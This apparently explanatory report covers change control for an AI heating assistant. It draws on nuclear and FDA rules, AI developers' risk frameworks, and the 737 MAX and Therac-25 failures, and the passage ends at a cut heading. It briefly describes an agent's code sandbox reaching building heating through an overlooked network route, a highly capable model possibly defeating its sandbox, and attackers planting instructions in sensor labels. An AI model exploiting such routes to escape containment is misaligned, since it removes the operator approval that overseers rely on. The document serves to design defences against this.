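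Under the standard, an impact analysis covers the effect of a change on other functions and components, including those in other systems. According to exida's *So What's an Impact Analysis*, engineers should record the new feature or the problem, its root cause, the effect of the solution on anything connected to it, and the earliest lifecycle stage where the change applies. They then return to that stage and work forward. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* recommends that a second competent person, independent of the first, review and approve the findings.

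When the engineer corrects a spelling mistake on a button in the building assistant, she goes back only to the code. For the ticketing plugin in release 3, she goes back to the design, because the plugin adds a path out of the product. For the overnight runs in release 5, she goes all the way back to the hazard analysis, which assumed that an operator would be there to approve each setting.

This method is good at catching a change that looks like a small edit but contradicts an early decision. Boeing's redesign of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, was such a change. The method's drawback is that a day of coding can lead to weeks of repeated analysis and testing. It also depends on the engineer choosing the right lifecycle stage to start from. If she starts too late, she'll repeat tests whose assumptions no longer hold.

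### Eight criteria for nuclear plants

US nuclear plant operators make changes all the time, from replacing pumps to rewriting procedures, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't approve every one in advance. The rule 10 CFR 50.59 sets out when an operator may make a change without that approval. The operator assesses each change against the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the evaluations that show its equipment will work.

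The current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, begins with a narrow definition that works as a screen. A modification counts as a "change" only if it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Repainting a corridor normally does none of these. If a change would require an amendment to the technical specifications in the plant's licence, the operator must go to the regulator. Otherwise it applies eight criteria, and it needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

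- increase the frequency of an accident that the report already evaluates by more than a minimal amount
- increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction by more than a minimal amount
- increase the consequences of such an accident by more than a minimal amount
- increase the consequences of such a malfunction by more than a minimal amount
- make a different type of accident possible
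- make possible a malfunction with a different result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the method of evaluation that the report uses

The word "minimal" dates from 1999, when the NRC was replacing an older test under which operators asked whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999). Any possible increase in the probability of an accident could count as one, so even trivial changes could need approval.

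Two details of the rule are useful for AI products. First, the "procedures" it covers include "assumed operator actions and response times", so an operator can't treat removing a person from a safety procedure as only a staffing matter. Second, the criterion on barriers, unlike those on frequency, has no allowance for minimal changes. An architectural safety commitment is closer to the barrier criterion, because a promise that the model cannot change the heating without approval doesn't allow even a few exceptions.

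The criteria are good for catching new kinds of failure, which an engineer could miss if she only asked whether the known ones had become more likely. When an operator makes a change without an amendment, it must write down why it didn't need one, send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months, and keep the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. Because the operator judges its own change, it may be too optimistic about whether an effect is "more than minimal". But an inspector can use the written reasons to challenge that judgement later, and NRC's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) gives inspectors guidance on doing so.

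### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for manufacturers that want to retrain a device's AI model every few months. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, under which a manufacturer can make a bounded set of future changes without a new submission for each one.

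FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- **Description of Modifications:** each planned change, the reason for it, and how the device should perform afterwards.
- **Modification Protocol:** how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
- **Impact Assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

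The current edition, which FDA (2025) issued in August 2025, has the same three parts. It also includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change still needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

Changes suitable for the plan include retraining on new data from the same kind of patient and accepting images from another make of scanner. They must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. If a change fails its tests for a reason connected with the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. Departing from the plan generally puts the device in breach of US law, and the FDA can even seize it. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

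The plan lets people have the argument before anyone is waiting for the feature. It also prevents a team from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. But the manufacturer has to do a lot of work early, some of it on changes it may never make, and the plan doesn't help with ideas nobody foresaw.

The building assistant's vendor could use the same approach for routine changes. It could approve in advance any temperature sensor from another maker that uses a read-only account and passes the existing tests. A plan to "add tools as customers need them" would be useless because nobody could test it.

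### What triggers a new assessment at AI developers

The companies that make the models have their own rules for when to reassess risk. A vendor might hope these rules also apply when its product gains a new tool.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to treating a new tool as a reason for review. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and updates that prove unexpectedly capable. It also covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as "significant new features", if the change means an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

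A new permission can trigger a review even without a new model. One of the safety claims that OpenAI lists is "System Architecture", meaning that the system's design and restricted permissions leave a model without the means to cause harm. If a safeguards report relied on that claim, a new tool could invalidate the report.

However, the framework applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A plugin that let a model turn off the heating in 40 buildings would do far less harm than that. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but the April 2025 version was still in use in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the Astra model had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity.

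The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar trigger, judging by how OpenAI applies it. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI (2026) commits to updating its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the model's risks. One of its examples is a model whose "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk".

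OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. A model could therefore gain a dozen integrations between two of these checks without the schedule requiring a new report. The separate trigger for integrations would still apply, but only if someone noticed that the integrations had together materially increased the risk.

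GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version of Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards at each capability level, and that Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. A new tool therefore mattered mainly if it helped a model reach a level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, provides for Risk Reports, with rules on their scope, timing and external review. Such reports can take new tools into account, but they focus on catastrophic risk, so a vendor can't rely on them to protect a promise about radiators.

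A vendor with an architectural commitment should review new permissions more closely than new models, which is almost the reverse of the developers' priorities. The graph test assumes that the model produces the most damaging text possible, so a new model with the same tools usually doesn't change the result. A new permission can break the commitment even if the model stays the same.

The exception is a model that can defeat the barrier itself. OpenAI writes that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. If the building assistant ran such a model with the code-execution tool from release 4, the vendor would have to recheck whether the sandbox could contain it.

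### A screening form for product teams

A small vendor can combine these methods into a procedure with four parts: a short form, a full analysis if the answers require one, a signed decision, and conditions for undoing the release. The engineer proposing the feature answers the form's seven questions.

1. Can any model now cause a change to data, settings or equipment that it couldn't cause before, directly or through another program?
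2. Does the feature add or widen a credential, a permission or a network connection?
3. Will a model read text from a new source?
4. Will any other system, including a customer's, start acting on what the product writes?
5. Will a person check less, check later, or approve more at once?
6. Does the feature, or a new model, contradict an assumption in a decision record or require a change to one of its tests?
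7. Counting every change since the last full analysis, has anything in the baseline passed its limit?

An answer of "yes" or "not sure" triggers a full analysis. The baseline in the last question lists facts about the product at the time of the most recent full analysis, such as its tools, its credentials, the arrows in its graph and the number of buildings one approval can affect.

The form should take about ten minutes to fill in, or a little over eight hours a month for 50 changes, and someone outside the feature's team should check the answers. If half the answers were yes, engineers would soon learn to answer no, so the vendor needs a list of changes it has approved in advance, as in an FDA plan. New colours and corrected help pages could skip the form.

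#### The full analysis

The engineer finds every safety claim, assumption and test the change affects and identifies the earliest stage the work must return to. She redraws the graph, including the customers' systems, and repeats the graph test. She then estimates how many buildings a single error could affect, how long people would take to notice it, and how long to reverse it.

Suppose an error affects *n* buildings, people notice it after *d* hours, and an operator then corrects the buildings one after another, taking *r* hours for each. The total time that buildings spend on a wrong setting is

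*E* = *nd* + *rn*(*n* + 1)/2 building-hours.

The first term is the time before anyone notices. The second is the time buildings wait during the repair, since the last one stays wrong until the operator has corrected all the others. If one command can restore all the buildings at once in *r* hours, the total is only *n*(*d* + *r*).

#### The decision and the rollback

A release decision should give the date and the names of the people who made it, not only their job titles, so that someone can later ask them why. "The team was comfortable" does not count as a decision because it names nobody. The people deciding can release the feature, release it with conditions, refuse it, or supersede the commitment.

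The vendor should set the conditions for rollback before release, when it has less reason to explain away a bad sign. It also has to decide what to do while the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a sensible default for the company's research systems. When monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts three teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

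A rollback is only useful if the feature's effects are reversible. An operator can restore a heating setting, but a job applicant may already have read a mistaken rejection email. For a feature with irreversible effects, the vendor has to prevent the error or limit how many people it can affect.

### Release 5 under review

Release 5 adds scheduled overnight runs with no operator. As proposed, the assistant would calculate new settings for all 40 buildings at 1 a.m. and send them to the apply service, which would accept them without waiting for a click. This example assumes the vendor has already closed the ticket path from release 3 and isolated the code-execution tool from release 4.

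A reviewer who looked only for new tools would probably pass this feature. It uses the same model, credential, network connections and sources of text. The apply service can already write these settings, and no new system acts on the results.

But three answers on the form are still clearly yes. Nobody checks the settings before they take effect, which contradicts the assumption in ADR 12 that operators read each suggestion before they click. The number of buildings whose settings can change at once has also risen from one to 40. The analysis then shows that the commitment forbids the feature, because it explicitly covers scheduled runs. The graph now has a path from the model to the heating that bypasses the operator.

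The vendor could refuse the feature, but customers have good reason to want it, since a building that starts warming at the right time will be comfortable when people arrive. An engineer suggests an amended version in which the assistant proposes that night's setting for each building in the afternoon. The operator approves the settings one at a time before going home, which takes about ten minutes for 40 buildings at 15 seconds each. The apply service stores the approved settings and writes exactly those at 1 a.m.

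This version keeps the rule, because an operator has seen and approved every change. But the assistant can't respond if the weather turns colder at midnight. The version also changes the mechanism, because the tests in ADR 12 require the apply service to reject old approvals, and these would be more than seven hours old. The vendor therefore has to write a new record that sets an expiry time, say 2 a.m., and test that the service rejects anything later.

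An operator can still approve bad settings. If a faulty weather forecast lowers all 40 suggestions, she may approve them all without checking each one. The engineer therefore adds an alarm that pages an on-call colleague when a room drifts two degrees from its expected temperature, and a command that restores every building's previous setting.

| Version | Buildings one error could affect | Time to notice | Time to reverse | Building-hours on a wrong setting |
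|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 4, with an operator present | 1 | 20 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.4 |
| Release 5 as proposed | 40 | 6 hours | 3 minutes per building, in turn | 281 |
| Amended version, all buildings | 40 | 2.5 hours | 5 minutes for all | 103 |
| Amended version, trial | 5 | 2.5 hours | 5 minutes for all | 13 |

In the proposed version, nobody notices the error until the operator arrives at 7 a.m. By then, the 40 buildings have spent 240 building-hours on the wrong setting, and correcting them by hand adds another 41. The total of 281 building-hours is more than 700 times the figure for release 4, although the model is no more likely to make a mistake.

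The alarm offers only limited protection. If a building cools by about one degree an hour, a room takes two hours to get cold enough to set off the alarm, and the on-call engineer needs another half hour to respond. A more sensitive alarm would go off whenever a caretaker opened a window. Limiting the number of buildings is easier than noticing a problem sooner, so the engineer recommends a trial in five of them.

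These figures measure how long a setting is wrong, but the harm depends on what the setting is. An empty office at 16 degrees overnight is harmless, and the frost thermostat still protects the pipes. A block of flats for elderly tenants would need a stricter limit, and the vendor should leave it out of the trial.

The decision could read as follows.

> **Overnight heating runs (release 5).** We refuse the feature as proposed because it breaks the heating rule, but we approve the amended version for five office buildings until 31 January 2027. Adding more buildings needs a new decision. J. Ferreira, head of engineering, and P. Lindqvist, safety lead, made this decision on 16 November 2026. Before release, we must replace ADR 12 with a record that covers stored approvals, tell customers, and rehearse the restore command in all five buildings. The on-call engineer will turn off the schedule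 and restore the previous settings, without asking anyone first, if (1) any setting differs from the one that the operator approved; (2) the alarm goes off and the on-call engineer can't explain it within 30 minutes; (3) the restore command fails its weekly test; or (4) an operator approves all five settings in under ten seconds on three evenings in a row.

The last condition deals with an operator who has stopped reading. Ten seconds is a crude measure, because an experienced operator might read five numbers that quickly on a mild evening. But a false alarm leads only to a conversation and a few nights of manual settings.

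### When a team splits a large change

Any screening step gives people a reason to make their changes look small. A team that expects a refusal for release 5 could ship it in pieces. The team first lets approvals last an hour, so an operator can apply a setting after a meeting, and then extends them until the next morning. In the next release, an operator can approve settings for five buildings with one click. Later the product pre-selects any suggestion within half a degree of yesterday's setting, and eventually it applies the pre-selected suggestions unless someone objects. The heating now changes overnight without anyone's approval, yet each release differed only slightly from the one before.

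The team needn't be dishonest. Five engineers who have never met could make these changes over a year, each responding to a reasonable complaint.

A screen that compares each release with the previous one can't prevent small increases from adding up to a large one. Suppose the vendor requires a full analysis only when a release increases the possible building-hours by more than 10%. Eight releases that each add exactly 10% would all pass, yet the possible building-hours would more than double, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.14. If the vendor instead compares each release with the last one that had a full analysis, the second release would require a new analysis, because the total increase would already be 21%.

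The nuclear rule only partly solves this problem. It treats the safety analysis report as including the changes the operator has evaluated since the last update, so an engineer assessing a new pump has to consider last year's new valve. That helps her notice dangerous combinations. But the reference point moves with each change, so the rule as written could let a long series of minimal increases in risk add up to a large one. The operator's regular reports give the NRC a chance to notice this, and the criterion on barriers still sets a fixed limit.

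The FDA's approach is better suited to this. Its guidance recommends testing each newly modified device against both the last modified version and the original, which shows the effect of the latest change and how much the device has changed in total. The impact assessment also has to cover the plan's changes together, which makes it harder to defend each one separately.

The building assistant's vendor can do the same with its baseline. Some entries are numeric limits, such as one building per click and one minute before an approval expires. Others are lists, where any addition counts as a change. The first piece of the split change extends approvals from a minute to an hour, so it fails the screen. Pre-selecting suggestions has no numeric limit, but it makes the operator check less, so it also leads to a full analysis if the vendor answers the question about checking honestly.

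Only a signed full analysis may reset the baseline. If passing the screen could reset it, the team would get a new allowance for change with every release. Even with full analyses, small approved changes can add up, so the people who sign should also see the figures for release 1 and judge whether the total change since then is acceptable.

A cumulative baseline includes only the changes someone has recorded. If a customer connects new software to the assistant's tickets, the vendor's list no longer describes the whole system. The vendor should repeat the full analysis every six months, even if every new feature has passed screening, and ask customers again what acts on the assistant's output. It shouldn't copy OpenAI's exemption for models whose capabilities haven't changed, because a model's access can grow even if the model itself doesn't change.

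## Two failures of change control: the 737 MAX and the Therac-25

Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both reviewed MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX airliner, but neither assessed its growth as a whole. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. In both cases, engineers had relied on a safety argument made for an earlier design.

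### What MCAS was for

In 2011, under pressure from a new Airbus model, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too high, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

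The handling problem appeared in a wind-up turn, a high-speed manoeuvre that the FAA requires in certification tests. The control column's resistance slackened as pilots pulled back, but FAA rules require a smooth response. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, then settled on software. This software, MCAS, would push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a large movable surface at the tail.

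The original version activated only when both the angle of attack and the G-force (a measure of how hard an aircraft is turning or pulling up) were high, which rarely happens in commercial flight. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

Boeing had already put a system called MCAS on a military refuelling tanker, the KC-46. The tanker's version used two angle sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. A pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column. The 737 MAX also had two sensors, but its MCAS used only one of them on each flight. It could activate repeatedly, and pulling back did not stop it.

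### How MCAS grew

In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this case. Boeing removed the G-force trigger because an aircraft can approach a low-speed stall without a hard turn. It also raised the maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees because the stabiliser has less effect at lower speeds.

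Each change was a reasonable answer to a handling problem, but together they made a broken sensor far more dangerous. Under the original design, a false angle reading would have had no effect unless the G-force was also high. After the redesign, a false reading could make MCAS push the nose down shortly after take-off, moving the stabiliser four times as far. If the pilot corrected it, MCAS could activate again five seconds later. In a simulator, investigators found that after two activations without a correction, the control column became too heavy to move. At the original 0.6 degrees per activation, MCAS would have had to activate nine times to move the stabiliser as far as two activations did at 2.5 degrees.

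| Design decision | What Boeing assessed | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Original high-speed version | Pilots' reactions to a false activation, in a simulator | The FAA knew about MCAS but not about the slowest reaction |
| Low-speed operation without the G-force trigger, March 2016 | Handling, in test flights, but Boeing did not update the certification plans | FAA test pilots knew, but the offices overseeing Boeing's delegated work and pilot training did not |
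| Increase to 2.5 degrees, March 2016 | Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments | The same people as for low-speed operation |
| Use of one sensor, kept throughout | An engineer questioned it in December 2015, but Boeing kept it | The chief project engineer did not know |
| Repeated activation, kept after a test flight in June 2016 | A meeting decided against a redesign or more flight tests | Boeing recorded the reasoning in an email, not in formal certification documents |

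As early as 2012, Boeing had evidence against one of its main assumptions, that pilots would react quickly to a false activation. In the simulator tests, one pilot reacted in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", a certification term for failures likely to kill several people. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that Boeing settled on a reaction time of four seconds or less, which helped put the failure in the less severe "major" category, where a second sensor was not required. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document but apparently never gave it to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.

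Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound familiar. In 2013, employees planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". The description was technically correct, but it gave the FAA's engineers less reason to look closely. A Boeing engineer authorised to certify work on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

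On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign. About three hours later, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA's training specialists to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual, because it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That had been true of the first version. The specialists agreed, and learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign when he made the request.

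Boeing's engineers did ask the right questions. In June 2016, one asked what would happen if the angle data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

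### Boeing's response and the redesign

Boeing denied hiding MCAS. It told the committee in 2020 that employees had repeatedly named the system to regulators and described it as new. It also said it had told the FAA about the low-speed extension many times, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in test flights. Boeing's experts had discussed repeated activation and concluded that pilots could manage it with familiar techniques.

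The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, criticize Boeing severely but acknowledge that some communications with the FAA included the new operating range. An international panel of aviation authorities and the Transportation Department's inspector general also found that FAA engineers had lacked important details. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. This is a problem for anyone designing a change process, because a company could apparently comply with the rules and still leave the people responsible for safety unaware of a major change.

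Repeating the safety assessment in 2016 might not have been enough, because Boeing could have kept the four-second assumption and given the stronger version the same "major" rating. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced all the alarms that a failed sensor could set off at the same time. A useful reassessment would have included those alarms and tested whether pilots reacted in time.

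Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, after MCAS activated more than 20 times. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both aircraft, one angle-of-attack sensor gave a faulty reading. An alert should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but on more than 80% of the fleet it did not work because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing had known about this since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working.

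The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and approved its return in November 2020. Boeing initially concentrated on when MCAS activates and resets, but the FAA widened the review to the system around it. The FAA (2020) lists the main changes:

- MCAS uses both angle sensors, so one faulty reading can't activate it.
- It activates only once each time the angle gets too high.
- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilot still has enough control to counter it.
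- A separate monitor detects and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands from the flight computers.
- Pilots receive new training and emergency procedures.

The first two changes gave the MAX safeguards similar to those on the tanker. The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. This is better than replacing the four-second assumption with a more realistic one, because the safety argument no longer depends on reaction time. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the review and made all the approvals for the MCAS changes itself.

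### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays, the machine fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target, and a filter spread and weakened the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment for each treatment into place. If the machine fired the stronger beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

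*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the danger to a change from earlier models. The Therac-6 and Therac-20 were based on machines that could run without a computer, and they kept those machines' hardware safeguards. The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented the beam from turning on in an unsafe state. AECL designed the Therac-25 around computer control and chose not to duplicate all of this hardware. For its software, AECL adapted the Therac-6 code and borrowed routines from the Therac-20.

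AECL left programming errors out of its March 1983 safety analysis, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ but did not justify the figure.

The software had a serious error. If an operator typed "x" for X-rays and then corrected it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position, but another part missed the correction and left the beam set for X-rays. Experienced operators typed fast enough to trigger the error. After operators complained about data entry, AECL had also sped it up by letting them copy values with the return key instead of retyping them.

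The Therac-20 had the same error. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. He found that the students' unusual ways of correcting entries triggered the error, and that the protective circuits stopped the beam each time. This protective hardware, which AECL left out of the Therac-25, was part of the reason the software had harmed no patients and seemed safe.

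A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. These are the six known overdoses:

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer, but would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose |
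| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Survived with minor disability and scarring |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the machines and claimed they were safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". Staff at Yakima later cited this claim as a reason they had not suspected an overdose. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check of the turntable's position, and Canada's regulator asked for one too, but AECL did not install one at the time.

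After the Tyler accidents, AECL told hospitals to remove the up-arrow key, which operators used to make corrections, and tape over its contacts. The second Yakima accident had a different cause. A counter that could hold only numbers up to 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the software skipped its check of the turntable. An AECL manager said the hardware and software changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident. The changes included a circuit to shut off an excessive beam independently of the software, which can stop an overdose even if nobody has found the error that causes it.

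In February 1987, US and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. By July, the company was on the fifth revision of its correction plan. The changes included an independent shut-off circuit, a separate sensor for the turntable and a hardware interlock. After a further safety analysis, AECL added independent interlocks for two more functions, because inspecting the code had not given enough confidence in those functions.

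Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that information about how AECL developed the Therac-25 software is partial because nobody officially investigated the accidents. The errors behind the Tyler accidents and the second Yakima accident are known, but the causes of the other three remain uncertain.

### The inherited safety argument

An inherited safety argument is one that a team carries over to a changed system without checking whether its assumptions still hold. Boeing argued that pilots could handle a false activation of MCAS, which was easier to believe when MCAS made small movements in rare conditions. AECL trusted software that had been used for years, but the earlier machines had hardware to catch the software's mistakes.

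Boeing had written down its assumption about reaction time, so a reviewer could have challenged it. AECL's reliance on the old hardware was harder to notice. Its quality assurance manager learned only after the accidents that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. A decision record that lists assumptions would help in Boeing's situation, but it can't include an assumption that nobody has recognised. Before relying on a good safety record, a reviewer should therefore ask what else was preventing harm.

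The building assistant's vendor could easily make AECL's mistake. Suppose the assistant has made 10,000 suggestions and no building has become dangerously cold. A product manager might cite this record in favour of letting the assistant run overnight without approval. But if operators rejected 30 dangerous suggestions, the record is partly due to them. At the same rate, an assistant that applied 40 settings a night without approval would apply a dangerous one about every eight nights. To calculate this rate, the vendor has to keep both the rejected and the applied suggestions.

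Leveson and Turner write that safety "is a quality of the system in which the software is used". They recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later changes don't accidentally undo those decisions, and they suggest that rewriting software may often be safer than reusing it. These two cases are weaker support for rewriting, because both are famous failures and don't show how often reuse goes well. The cases do support checking old assumptions whenever a team reuses a design.

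Regulators can also encourage manufacturers to reuse safety arguments from earlier products. For the Therac-25, the FDA required only a notification that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FAA approved the MAX by amending the certificate for an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Such rules avoid a lot of repeated work, but they also reward manufacturers for describing a change as small. An AI vendor has a similar incentive if its customers demand a security review for every "new integration" but not for an "improvement".

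### Where the comparison with AI products fails

Boeing could not sell the MAX without the FAA's approval, and regulators could stop airlines from flying it. The vendor of an office heating assistant can usually release a new feature without outside approval. It therefore has less reason to hide a change from a regulator, but customers may be the first people outside the company to discover a mistake.

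AI vendors can usually withdraw a feature much faster than Boeing or AECL could fix their machines. The MAX was grounded for 20 months, and AECL did not expect to finish its software updates until late 1989 or early 1990. A vendor can often disable a plugin in minutes, which justifies a lighter review for features whose effects are reversible. But a fast rollback helps only once someone recognises the problem. More than four months passed between the two MAX crashes, and the Therac-25 overdoses continued for 19 months while AECL repeatedly told hospitals that the machine could not have caused them.

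AI products also face deliberate attacks, which played no part in either case. Aircraft sensors fail by accident, and the operator at Yakima pressed the button on the 256th pass by chance. But the contractor who can edit the building assistant's sensor labels can try different instructions until one works. A year without an incident is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI product, because it may only mean that nobody has tried to attack it yet.

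## Checking each release for drift

The screening form depends on an engineer noticing that her feature gives the model more reach. Some changes, such as a colleague's edit to a firewall rule or a supplier's update to a tool, never come with a form. The vendor can catch many of these changes with automatic checks on every build, the process that turns the current code into a version the vendor could ship. A failed check stops the build until someone fixes the product or signs a decision.

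### Comparing permissions with the last approved list

The vendor keeps a text file listing the permissions in the last approved release, and each build generates a new list from the finished product. If the new list has a line that the approved one lacks, the build stops. A changed line counts as new, so replacing "operator's click" with "none" would also stop the build.

This is the approved list for release 3, after the buildings' owner set the maintenance software to ignore the assistant's tickets:

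```
WHO              MAY      WHAT                     GATE
model            read     sensor data              none
model            read     tickets                  none
model            create   tickets                  none
apply service    write    temperature settings     operator's click
```

Release 4 adds the code-execution tool, and the comparison marks two new lines with a plus sign:

```
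  WHO              MAY      WHAT                     GATE
  model            read     sensor data              none
  model            read     tickets                  none
  model            create   tickets                  none
  apply service    write    temperature settings     operator's click
+ model            run      any program in sandbox   none
+ sandbox          read     copied sensor data       none
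```

Both lines stop the build, but a reviewer could approve the second in a minute. The first, "run any program", matters more because its effect depends on what the sandbox can reach, whereas every other line names the data or settings involved.

An automatically generated list of tools can be incomplete. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) compared an automatic extractor with two people who read the source code of MCP servers. The people identified 319 destructive tools. The extractor found 188 of these and flagged only 54. Developers had often registered the tools it missed through wrappers or generated them from tables. The vendor should therefore start the finished product and request its list of tools, as a client would, instead of searching the code for them. Even a complete list of tools leaves out network routes and anything that customers' software does with the assistant's output.

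### A write that must fail

The design for release 4 gives the sandbox no network route to any building, and the permission list shows none. To check this, the build runs a program in the sandbox that tries to set a room in a test building to 17 degrees. The test passes only if the room's setting stays the same.

Suppose the setting changes to 17. The engineer traces the route and finds that a colleague once connected the machine that now hosts the sandbox to the test building's network to collect sensor data. The heating controllers accept commands from any machine on that network without a password, so the program needed neither a credential nor a heating tool. The vendor's list missed this route because it was generated only from credentials and tools. If the same machine also collects data from customers' buildings, release 4 would have let the model change their heating. The engineer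 removes the connection, adds network connections to the list and keeps the test.

The test has to read the setting from the controller itself, because a program can return an error after it has already made the change. Before the forbidden writes are tried, the build should send a permitted change through the apply service, with an operator's approval, and confirm that it works. Otherwise, if the test building is offline, every forbidden write fails and the product looks safe.

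A forbidden-write test covers only the routes someone thought to try, and a customer's network may differ from the one in the test building. If the customer agrees, the vendor could repeat the test on site by trying to set a room to its current temperature, then checking the controller's log for an accepted command.

### Architecture rules as tests

Testing every small edit in a test building is slow and expensive, so the vendor can also check the code. Packt's *Post-compile fitness function* defines a fitness function as a function that determines how well an architecture meets a specific aim. Developers usually run these alongside their other automated tests.

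ArchUnit, a free library, does this for Java programs. It reads the compiled code, works out which parts use which others, and checks these dependencies against rules. The building assistant's vendor could write a rule that only the code handling operators' clicks may call the apply service. If a developer later calls the service from the scheduling code, the test fails and reports the rule, the offending method and the line number.

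By default, ArchUnit fails any rule that matches no code. Otherwise, if a developer renamed a code package, a rule about the old name would keep passing without checking anything.

ArchUnit also lets a team "freeze" a rule that existing code breaks. It stores the current violations and from then on reports only new ones, which makes it practical to add rules to an old product. But the refreeze setting accepts every current violation and reports success, so a developer in a hurry could use it to hide a new path to the heating. The vendor should require the same signature for refreezing as for resetting the baseline.

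Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, likes that ArchUnit runs in a team's existing tests but notes that it supports only Java. Checks of this kind examine dependencies inside one program, so they would have missed the ticket path in the original release 3.

### When a connected tool changes

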